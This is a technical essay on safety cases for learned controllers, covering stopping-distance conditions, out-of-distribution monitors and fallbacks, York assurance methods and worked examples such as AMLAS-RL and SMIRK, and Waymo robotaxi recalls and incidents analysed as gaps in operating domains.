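Suppose the grocery robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s towards a stationary pedestrian three metres away. At constant speed, it would reach the pedestrian in two seconds. Stopping takes one second on dry brick, so the condition holds if detection takes less than one second. On wet leaves that limit braking to 0.5 m/s², stopping takes three seconds, and the condition fails even if detection is instant.

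This version is stricter than necessary, because the robot covers less ground as it slows down. For a braking fallback, a more exact condition compares distances:

$$v\,t_{\text{detection}}+\frac{v^2}{2b}<d$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $b$ the deceleration and $d$ the distance to the pedestrian. This allows a delay of 1.5 seconds on dry brick but only 0.5 seconds, or five steps, on leaves, including any time needed to switch controllers. The detector based on window statistics took an average of 49.2 steps in the moon-landing tests. The robot would travel more than seven metres in that many steps.

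The robot's safety case needs the share of faults that the detector catches within five steps, measured separately for each type of fault and at the threshold the robot will use. An average delay is the wrong figure for this purpose. If a detector raises an alarm after one step in 90% of cases and never in the other 10%, its average delay under the benchmark's rule is about 34 steps, which describes none of the cases.

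Wet leaves pose a further problem for any detector that checks the robot's movements. At a steady speed, the robot may move exactly as predicted. Its movements differ from the prediction only when it brakes, and by then the policy has already started the manoeuvre that the fallback would have commanded, so the alarm comes too late to help with that stop, however fast the detector is.

The robot could instead brake briefly every minute, when nobody is near, and measure the deceleration. If the test shows slippery ground, the robot can keep going at a lower speed. Suppose it reliably detects people three metres ahead and needs one second to react. With a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the distance condition requires

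$$v+v^2<3$$

which limits the speed to about 1.3 m/s. If a damaged sensor also reduces the detection range to 1.5 metres, the limit falls to about 0.8 m/s. The operator would in effect replace one fixed ODD with a set of narrower ones, each for a particular state of the robot and its surroundings. This works for departures that the robot can measure in advance, but it provides no protection against a sudden fault.

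### Choosing a fallback

In the design process described by Haider and colleagues, developers define the ODD, work out how unknown events could show up in the task, choose a detector to match, set its threshold and finally find a suitable fallback. They note that doing nothing, which for the simulated spacecraft means switching off the engines and falling, may be enough in some applications.

They also discuss an earlier proposal to put a monitor in front of the learned controller and hand control to a safe fallback when necessary. Its proponents say that only the recovery system would then need certification. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar "safety wrapper" that checks observed behaviour against learned behaviour. This approach is attractive because a simple fallback is much easier to verify than a neural network. But the safety argument then relies on the monitor to hand over control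 in time, and the detection results above offer limited support for the claim that it will.

The right fallback for the robot depends on where it is. Stopping is usually reasonable on a wide pavement. On a crossing, stopping leaves the robot in the path of cars, so continuing to the nearest kerb is better. From the middle of a seven-metre road, this takes about 2.3 seconds at normal speed. The controller that drives the robot to the kerb has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm, such as a slippery surface or a failed camera. Its tests therefore need to include those conditions, even though the main policy's tests did not.

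The more false alarms a monitor raises, the safer its fallback must be. With the rates in the earlier calculation, only about one alarm in 400 is real. Suppose each alarm causes a separate stop, and carrying on in an abnormal condition would injure somebody one time in 100. Even if stopping always prevented that injury, the monitor would reduce injuries overall only if fewer than one stop in 40,000 caused an injury. A small robot on a pavement might meet this requirement, but one that stops in traffic probably would not. The developers could therefore use a sensitive threshold on pavements and have the robot check for unfamiliar conditions at the kerb, before it starts to cross.

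## Worked safety cases for reinforcement-learning controllers

Few complete safety cases for learned controllers are public. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) gives two reasons: publishing a safety case can reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers, and writing one takes a large team a long time. The published examples are research demonstrations. Most use methods from the University of York, which separate the safety case for a whole machine from the case for its learned part.

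### How the operating context reaches the learned part

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies to whole machines. It divides the claim that a machine is safe throughout its life into two parts. One covers operation inside a defined context, and the other covers operation outside it, whether a human has taken over or the machine has strayed. For the second part, developers have to show that the machine detects the boundary, crosses it safely and then keeps the risk to a minimum.

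An Operational Domain Model (ODM) is a more general name for an ODD. SAE defines an ODD as the conditions a system is designed for, whereas an ODM is the scope within which developers can demonstrate that the machine is acceptably safe. An ODM therefore excludes any condition for which developers have no evidence.

Developers first state what the machine does on its own. An office delivery robot might drive itself but rely on people to load it. The developers then model the environment by listing the elements that could affect safety, including those unrelated to the machine's task. Listing only "doors" is too coarse for the office robot because a lidar may not detect a translucent door, so the model should also specify what the doors are made of. But too much detail makes the number of combinations unmanageable. Last, the developers describe the scenarios that can arise within the model.

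Developers validate the model by arguing that it includes, in enough detail, every element that could affect safety. They check the scenarios through reviews by experienced people, simulations and comparison with field data. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an urban street, and they want confidence that the unlisted part is as small as possible. Yet their argument template includes the claim that the relevant scenarios are "completely and correctly identified". The developers of a street robot could not honestly make that claim, but they could describe how they searched for scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is low.

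A second York method, AMLAS, covers the learned component. Paterson and colleagues divide it into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Developers use the description of the operating environment at the scoping stage and again at deployment, when they test the trained model inside the whole machine. As Imrie and colleagues point out, AMLAS assumes that its input safety requirements are correct. The evidence for this has to come from the overall safety case.

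This division of work is sensible, because the people who train a policy should not have to repeat the hazard analysis for the whole machine. But an omission in the ODM can pass through all six stages. If the grocery robot's model lacks leaf cover, the safety requirements and training plan will omit it too, and the verification team will have no reason to test it. The finished robot could then slide into people in autumn. AMLAS is iterative, so developers can return to an earlier stage after a bad test result, but they will find the omission this way only if a test happens to include the missing condition.

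### A simulated delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the data stage. A policy learns by trial and error, so there is no fixed dataset to check. Instead, the developers write one plan for training and another for their own tests. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see while they build the system.

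The worked example is a two-wheeled vehicle in a simulator. It has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all placed at random. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. The requirements are that it reaches the goal with a probability of at least 0.6, spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The 20-step limit came from a guide-word analysis (HAZOP), which found that about 20 steps in total could put the goods at substantial risk. The collision limit protects the people who would have to recover a damaged vehicle.

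The policy received a reward for getting closer to the goal, a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, and a penalty of 10 for a collision, so one collision counted as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. Training ran for 500 episodes. Each episode could run for up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy would last, so that the policy could explore more.

The developers then ran 1,000 trials with random layouts. The verification team ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also built a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour from another 5,000 trials and used model checking to calculate the same quantities from that model.

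| | Requirement | Developers' trials | General verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the vehicle generally meets the requirements but misses the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise returning to the data stage to revise the training and testing plans. The example therefore ends without an accepted controller, and they discuss deployment only hypothetically. It shows the value of a separate verification team, whose targeted trials revealed a weakness hidden in the averaged results of 1,000 random trials.

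### What the trials establish

The general result is weaker than it looks. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the usual 95% interval for the success rate is

$$0.608 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.608\times0.392}{500}} \approx 0.608 \pm 0.043$$

or about 56.5% to 65.1%. The trials are consistent with a vehicle that meets the requirement and with one that falls short by three percentage points. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, it would take about 14,300 trials to bring the lower end of the interval up to 60%. That many runs may be affordable in a simulator. With only 500 trials, the vehicle would have needed about 322 successes.

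The same caution applies to the starts near the obstacle. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would have 144 or fewer successes in 250 trials nearly a quarter of the time, so the targeted trials do not establish whether the vehicle meets this requirement. The collision requirement has the best support. The interval from the general trials ends at about 7.4%, well below the limit, although the interval for starts near the obstacle extends to about 10.9%.

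For unsafe zones, the team compared the average number of steps across missions with a limit of 20 steps that applies to each mission. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in the zones and the fifth spent 58, the average would be only 15.6, but a fifth of the deliveries would put the goods at risk. The general trials averaged 15.51 steps. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, up to 74% of them could have exceeded 20 steps. The average of 23.48 steps near the obstacle is more informative, because it means that at least four of those 250 missions must have broken the limit. The team recorded the time in unsafe zones for every trial, so it could have reported the share of missions over 20 steps.

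The starts near the obstacle are inside the vehicle's domain, since the vehicle can start at any free spot. If 5% of missions began there and took 23.48 steps on average, while the others took 15.1, the overall average would be about 15.5. The overall average can therefore look acceptable even when missions from one part of the domain regularly exceed the limit.

The operator could exclude such starts from the domain, but this might not be enough. A vehicle that starts far away can also come within 0.3 metres of the obstacle on its route, and the policy may be no better at getting away then. The trials would have to separate the missions by the vehicle's closest distance to the obstacle. Otherwise the developers need to retrain the policy with more such starts and test it again.

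The success requirement also assumes surroundings where a stranded vehicle is harmless. In the developers' trials, about 32% of missions ran out of energy without reaching the goal or hitting the obstacle. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so most of the unsuccessful vehicles had far more energy than a normal trip needs and had probably become stuck or were circling. A required success rate of 60%, which accepts this many stranded vehicles, would be far too low for the grocery robot because it could stop on a road crossing.

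### What model checking adds

Model checking can give an exact answer about every possible run of a model. Each state in this model consisted of the vehicle's status, remaining energy, and distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team used the 5,000 trials to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another, then used the model checker to calculate how often the vehicle would arrive.

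The 60.4% result may be only a count of successful trials rather than independent confirmation of the tests. Energy falls by one unit at every step, so the energy level shows how many steps have passed. If the model tracks energy in single units, its calculated success rate equals the share of the 5,000 trials that reached the goal. The 95% interval for that share is about 59.0% to 61.8%, which includes values below the requirement. All the model's probabilities come from simulated trials, so it also cannot include anything that the simulator lacks.

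In a real safety case, an assessor would have to see the exact files behind these results to establish which formulas the team ran. As printed, the formulas for model checking swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so the first one requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The collision rate of 7.56% cannot come from 1,000 trials, since it would mean 75.6 collisions. These are presumably slips in the write-up, because the trained vehicle does avoid the obstacle.

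### When the simulator is the operating environment

The largest gap in the argument is that it leaves out unknown conditions, and more trials would not fix this. Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, can capture the vehicle's dynamics and environment perfectly. This is a reasonable simplification for a teaching example, but it means that everything that can happen to the vehicle is already in the simulator's code. The training environment therefore represents the operating domain by definition, and unforeseen conditions such as wet leaves or a police cordon cannot appear.

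Every result in the table assumes that the simulator is perfect. In a safety case, the developers of the grocery robot would have to replace that assumption with evidence, such as a comparison of simulated and measured stopping distances on each surface. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example with a physical robot that trains in simulation first, and they expect the move from simulation to the physical robot to require further evidence.

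The example also has no run-time monitor for unfamiliar conditions. If problems appeared at deployment, the team might add a "shield" that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. Because the example is confined to the simulator, the team does not have to show that such a shield would work in unfamiliar conditions.

An earlier argument gives monitoring and fallbacks much more weight. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, consider controllers that continue to learn in service, so that tomorrow's policy may differ from today's. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four smaller ones:

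- The current configuration is safe.
- The system can change its configuration safely as it learns.
- If it cannot do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The context of the top claim includes the environment, which also supplies the feedback the system learns from. A change in the environment can therefore alter both the policy and the conditions it faces. If pedestrians learn to jump out of the grocery robot's way, a robot that keeps learning might start to drive more aggressively, and the original safety case would no longer accurately describe the pedestrians or the robot.

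Bragg and Habli want developers to define leading indicators, which are warning signs that the system is moving towards danger. They acknowledge that a system can fail safe only if it recognises that it can no longer operate safely. They also note that a handover carries its own risk, so a car might do better to keep control until it has slowed down. Their paper sets out the structure of an argument but gives no evidence for any of its four claims. The detector experiments described earlier suggest that the ability to recognise danger in time would be among the hardest parts to support.

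### Where other worked cases get their domains

Three further examples differ in how they define the operating domain. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) chose a domain small enough for a complete safety case. SMIRK is a simulated emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians. Its learned parts are perception models for camera images, so this is not a reinforcement-learning case, but it follows AMLAS more completely than the other examples and all its material is public.

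SMIRK's ODD consists of single-lane rural asphalt with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h without other traffic, and there is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even this narrow domain needed a large safety case, with 34 items of evidence, so extending the domain to rain or busy roads would take substantial work.

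Borg and colleagues chose the types of pedestrian from the simulator's catalogue rather than from traffic observations or accident statistics. Among the catalogue's eight suitable figures, all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. The domain therefore matches what the simulator can draw, and the safety case contains no evidence that it also matches real country roads. The team doesn't claim that it does, and warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

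Within its small domain, SMIRK has much better evidence of coverage than the delivery vehicle. The team varied the speed, angle, distance and direction of movement to create 616 scenarios for each of eight figures, or 4,928 in all. Three of the figures, including the child, appear only in the final verification data, so the test covers people whose appearance is new to the model. This kind of grid suits a policy less well than a detector that judges single images, because a team can choose the grid point where the policy starts but not the situations that follow.

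The requirements and the ODD can still fail to match. SMIRK's ODD, as the paper summarises it, allows any single pedestrian, but the posture requirement covers only upright ones. Someone who has fallen in the road is therefore inside the ODD, but the system is not required to detect them.

In the second example, Sivakumar wrote a safety case for an existing controller, so the operational design domain was already set. The controller uses reinforcement learning to drive a Quanser QCar, a model car for research, through a four-way intersection with three other cars. Sivakumar did a hazard analysis and then applied the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment.

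This case omits the stages on data, learning and verification, where developers would show that training represented the intersection and that the policy works in situations it did not train on. The case therefore lacks systematic evidence that training and testing cover the domain, even though the domain is narrow and clearly described. A team that applies AMLAS after training may be unable to fill this gap if nobody recorded which situations the policy encountered in training.

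The third example has no stated ODD. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), developers answer a structured set of questions called SAFE-RL. The paper describes its three applications as small-drone systems, but the third application concerns small ground vehicles. One drone system avoids obstacles and keeps drones apart, and the other plans routes that save battery power.

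Three of the SAFE-RL questions are about the range of training scenarios, and another is about whether the design suits the real environment. These questions are useful, but the paper gives no limits on wind, light or airspace for the drones. Without such limits, a reader cannot check whether the training scenarios cover the domain, or tell when a drone has left it.

### What the cases do about unfamiliar conditions

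Dearstyne and colleagues used questions instead of claims because they worry that ordinary safety cases encourage people to confirm what they already believe. One question is whether the system can detect states outside its domain. The developer of the collision-avoidance system answered yes, citing the Mahalanobis distance from the training data and alerts when readings exceed fixed limits. The ground-vehicle expert also answered yes, but described an algorithm for detecting an adversary, which is a known threat.

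The developer of the route planner admitted to having no complete answer, and assumed that the drone already had some kind of anomaly detection and could recognise faulty routes. The paper marks all three answers with a tick, which hides the gap that the question exposed in the route planner. None of the answers includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a delay, so none of the three applications has measurements to support the claim that the system notices departures in time.

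In the model-car case, the search for dangerous conditions takes place in the hazard analysis, which rates each hazard by its severity, how easily people can control it, and how often the situation arises (exposure). The exposure rating is itself a context assumption. If the other cars at the intersection almost never run a red light, the rating is low and the safety requirements are less strict. The three other cars in the example reason at different levels, so their behaviour varies somewhat, but the example does not cover kinds of road user that the intersection model leaves out, such as cyclists.

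The SMIRK team tried to estimate how much its own reviews had missed. Several reviewers inspected the requirements independently, and the team applied capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems, so the second reviewer probably finds about half of all problems:

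$$N \approx \frac{12\times10}{6}=20$$

Together, the two reviewers have found 16 different problems, which leaves about four undiscovered. The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. The SMIRK reviewers all worked in automotive research and development. If their shared background makes them overlook the same problems, their lists overlap too much and the estimate of remaining problems is too low. Developers could also apply the method to a list of hazards.

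SMIRK is also the only one of these examples whose safety case includes a dedicated OOD detector. The detector is an autoencoder that compares camera images with the training data. The team tested it with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as stand-ins for unfamiliar objects. Each shape crosses the road in 20 scenarios, always at 4 m/s and at a right angle. The development data include some cylinders, and the final verification uses only cubes and pyramids.

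A plain pyramid moving across a country road is a poor substitute for a deer, a plastic bag or a fallen branch, even though it is unfamiliar. Good results on such shapes would be weak evidence of performance on objects that look more like people. Borg and colleagues list this problem among their lessons, noting that simulated data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples.

The order of the checks matters even more. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the pedestrian model processes the camera image, and the OOD detector runs only if that model reports a pedestrian. The detector can therefore prevent the car from braking for a traffic cone, but if dusk or dirt on the lens causes the model to miss a pedestrian, the detector does not run. The system thus has no general monitor to detect when it leaves its ODD.

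When the detector rejects an image, the system falls back to not braking. Borg and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a driver can do almost nothing about sudden, needless braking but can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. The fallback therefore depends on the driver paying attention.

At 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. If the driver takes one second to react and the car then slows at 7 m/s² (illustrative values), it stops in about 46 metres. To stop in time, the driver must therefore notice the pedestrian within about 1.6 seconds of the four-second mark. The first model might classify a person in an unusual costume as a pedestrian while the second flags an anomaly, in which case the car would not brake automatically. Safety then depends on the driver watching the road, but the published summary of the ODD does not mention the driver.

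## Evidence from robotaxis in service

Unlike the worked safety cases, which come from simulators and a model car, robotaxis have a record of what happened after release. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually changes the software or restricts where the cars may drive, and seldom has to send them to a garage.

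Waymo's cars run much the same software, so each recall covers a large part of the fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles, and every later Waymo recall has covered more than 3,000. The increase mainly reflects a larger fleet and does not mean the faults got worse.

The incidents reveal four kinds of gap. A condition may be missing from the developers' list, listed conditions may occur in an unseen combination, the system may handle a listed condition badly, or the car may leave its ODD because nothing stops it. Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell whether a learned component was at fault. An automated driving system can combine trained models with hand-written rules, and in its reports on floods, construction zones and school buses, Waymo names the whole system as the defective part and leaves the field for the cause blank.

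### A pedestrian away from a crossing

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, that Ryan and McDermid cite is the best-documented case of a missing condition. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in November 2019.

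According to the NTSB, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It did not determine that the car would hit her until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A feature meant to prevent needless braking then delayed any response by a second.

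The car was travelling at about 43 mph and was roughly 108 metres away when it first detected her. Braking at 7 m/s² (an illustrative value) would have stopped it in 26 metres. About 23 metres remained when the software identified the danger, and braking at the same rate would still have cut the speed to about 15 mph by the time the car reached her. It hit her at 39 mph. The human operator who served as the fallback had been looking at a phone.

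Anyone who has lived in a city knows that people cross roads away from crossings, but the design did not account for it. The street cleaners and wheelchair users who might review the grocery robot's hazard list would probably have named this condition at once. The misclassifications may have come from a learned model, but people chose which movements the software could predict and how long it should wait before braking.

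### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they "may slow but not stop" for such water.

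The car recognised the condition, so a better detector would not necessarily have helped. The failure was in the response. Waymo does not explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, so the software has to weigh one risk against the other. If the water is too deep with probability $q$, driving in causes an average harm of $H$ when it is, and stopping causes an average harm of $h$, the car should stop when

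$$qH > h$$

If driving into deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop whenever $q$ exceeds 2%. A car that stops only when $q$ is high would drive into many floods that it had correctly identified as possible. An engineer could have set the wrong threshold, or it could have resulted from training, and the public record does not show which.

On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected car. The remedy used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places where a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. This narrowed the ODD but, as Waymo describes it, did not change what a car does when it reaches the water. It was a sensible emergency measure because Waymo could apply it within hours, but it added the context assumption that forecasts and maps would identify a flood before a car got there.

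That assumption was in doubt within a month. AccuWeather reports that on 20 May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. At least one other car stalled in the city with water close to its headlights. Waymo paused its service in six cities. Either the new limits allowed cars onto those streets, or the cars were there despite the limits. The recall concerned only faster roads, so it may not have covered these streets.

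According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before San Francisco flooded that day, but one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere before the company paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports traffic jams behind cars that could not get through. Stopping at the edge of the water is safer than ending up in a creek, but a stopped car still blocks the street.

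In its May report, Waymo listed the final remedy as still in development. It responded to the November storm by again restricting the service, first running fewer cars and then none.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, after passing ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

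The 13 entries took place on only three days. Cars that run the same software and reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so this record is closer to three independent failures than to 13. The clustering also means that if the first car's entry had raised an alarm at once, Waymo could have blocked that stretch of road for the others.

The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so the failure there was in enforcing a boundary. A map that included them would have shown that the road was out of bounds, as a map check keeps the grocery robot out of Depot Lane. For the Bay Area, Waymo reports that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different repairs, because failing to recognise cones is a perception problem, while driving through recognised cones to avoid something else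 happens only when a construction zone and another hazard occur together. The car's developers may never have tested that combination.

Waymo's software update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department pointed to the earlier corrective actions, which had not prevented the new incidents.

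Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles by Rivers' count. At the end of November, the company had no final remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but the construction workers may have avoided harm partly through luck.

### School buses and a software update

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it could now classify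 a waiting car as being in the bus's way.

Although school buses, the law and the need to give way to priority vehicles had not changed, a safety case that reused old test results for stopping at school buses would have relied on evidence the update had made obsolete. A learned component may plausibly have contributed to the fault, because developers often train the models that predict other road users' behaviour. But Waymo does not specify the method, and its repair changed the priorities so that remaining still for the bus came first.

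Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it knew of had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because someone has to witness and report each violation, and schools close for much of the summer.

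### A blackout and a hidden police officer

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stationary in the streets. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's account, reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. Waymo explained that month that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

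An unlit traffic light was therefore a listed condition that the cars could usually handle. The trouble came from having many unlit lights and a limited number of people to answer questions. Tests with one car would not reveal this, however many junctions it crossed. Fleets can also fail together for other reasons. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in one city in April 2026.

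A collision on 8 May 2026 involved a more ordinary combination of conditions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed an officer's hand signals until something hid the officer from view. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, reports that passing traffic hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. If this is accurate, the car acted as if the command no longer applied once it could not see the officer. The Tempe software similarly discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Both cases depended on the order of events, which a grid of combined conditions does not test.

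### Classifying the events

| Event | Most likely kind of gap | Evidence about a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Missing condition | Possible misclassification by a model, with design choices that made it worse |
| San Antonio flood | Listed condition handled badly | None |
| Atlanta floods | Boundary not enforced, or drawn in the wrong place | None |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Boundary not enforced | Missed signs suggest a perception fault |
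| Bay Area lane closures | Unseen combination, or listed condition handled badly | Two possible faults, neither traced to a component |
| School buses | Listed condition handled badly | A new prediction method of unstated type |
| San Francisco blackout | Unseen combination | Waymo points to a backlog of requests to people |
| Hidden police officer | Unseen combination | None |

The classification is tentative because Waymo does not publish its full list of conditions or its test records. Only one event in the table is a clear case of a missing condition, but this does not show that such cases are rare. By the time a company files a recall report, it has named the condition and describes the fault as something the software does wrong. The report could therefore be nearly the same whether the company's engineers had never considered ramp closures or had tested them badly.

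Incidents like these move scenarios from unknown to known in ISO 21448's classification, but the San Antonio flood shows that a known scenario can still be unsafe.

### Field monitoring under UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It asks developers to keep checking the safety case against experience in service, using safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have to reconsider the claim even if nobody was hurt. For a robotaxi, three indicators might be:

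- the number of entries into closed lanes per million freeway miles;
- the share of floods detected on the road ahead in which the car stops before reaching the water;
- the number of floods that cars meet in areas where the weather controls show no elevated risk.

The last indicator directly tests a context assumption. After the San Antonio recall, it would have measured whether the interim remedy worked. Any car driving through a flood would have counted as evidence against the assumption, even if the water was shallow and the car crossed safely.

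A threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose the safety case claims at most one closed-lane entry per 10 million freeway miles, and the fleet drives 5 million such miles in a month. The claim then allows an average of 0.5 entries a month. If entries are independent, the probability of three or more is

$$1-e^{-0.5}\left(1+0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{2}\right)\approx 1.4\%$$

so three entries in a month would be good reason to doubt the claim. If all three cars entered the same closure, the evidence against the claimed rate is weaker, but the failure still needs investigation.

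Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known incident in the school-bus recall on 22 September 2025, three days before the first of 12 citations. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the repair began to reach cars on 5 November, 44 days after the first incident. However, NHTSA told the company that it had opened its own investigation after a media report of a car that failed to remain stopped for a bus. The school district in Austin separately documented 19 violations. Outsiders can thus supply evidence which a company misses in its own monitoring or takes longer to interpret.

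Like hazard lists, indicators tied to specific claims don't cover conditions that nobody considered, because no claim was written for them. Developers can partly compensate by monitoring general signs of trouble, such as hard braking, requests for remote help and public complaints. In Tempe, counting objects that changed class several times within a few seconds might have exposed the tracking problem before the crash, even if nobody had thought of pedestrians away from crossings.

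### Comparisons with human drivers

These incidents should be weighed against a large amount of uneventful driving. Alongside the November recalls, Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to company data from 170 million driverless miles, the cars are also 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which would be a reduction of about 92%.

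A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found a similar result. It counted two insurance claims for injuries over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With only two claims, the estimate is uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% interval, about seven claims, would mean a reduction of more than 70%. Swiss Re's claims data provided a benchmark from outside Waymo, although Waymo employees helped write the study.

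A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The falling rate supports the view that the cars are improving, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

The crash figures and the recalls are compatible because a recall can concern driving that causes no crash. A car that drives past workers in a closed lane without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to the record, which slightly improves the crash rate. The ODD also affects the comparison with human drivers. If robotaxis stay off the roads in storms, a fair benchmark has to exclude the miles people drive in storms. When Waymo stops driving on freeways, its crash rates before and after the change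 cover different mixes of roads.

A favourable average does not settle whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall. It had good reason to, because a low overall crash rate does not protect children on a street the cars handle badly. A software fault can also affect every car in the fleet at once, unlike one driver's bad habit.

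Service records are strongest as evidence that a gap exists, since one car in a creek disproves a claim that the fleet stops for floods. They can also give rates for events that have already happened, if someone records both the events and the miles. They are much weaker evidence about events that have not happened. By the $3/n$ rule, a kind of accident absent from 170 million representative miles could still occur as often as once every 57 million miles. Even 170 million miles without a death would fall short of the 275 million needed to show that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

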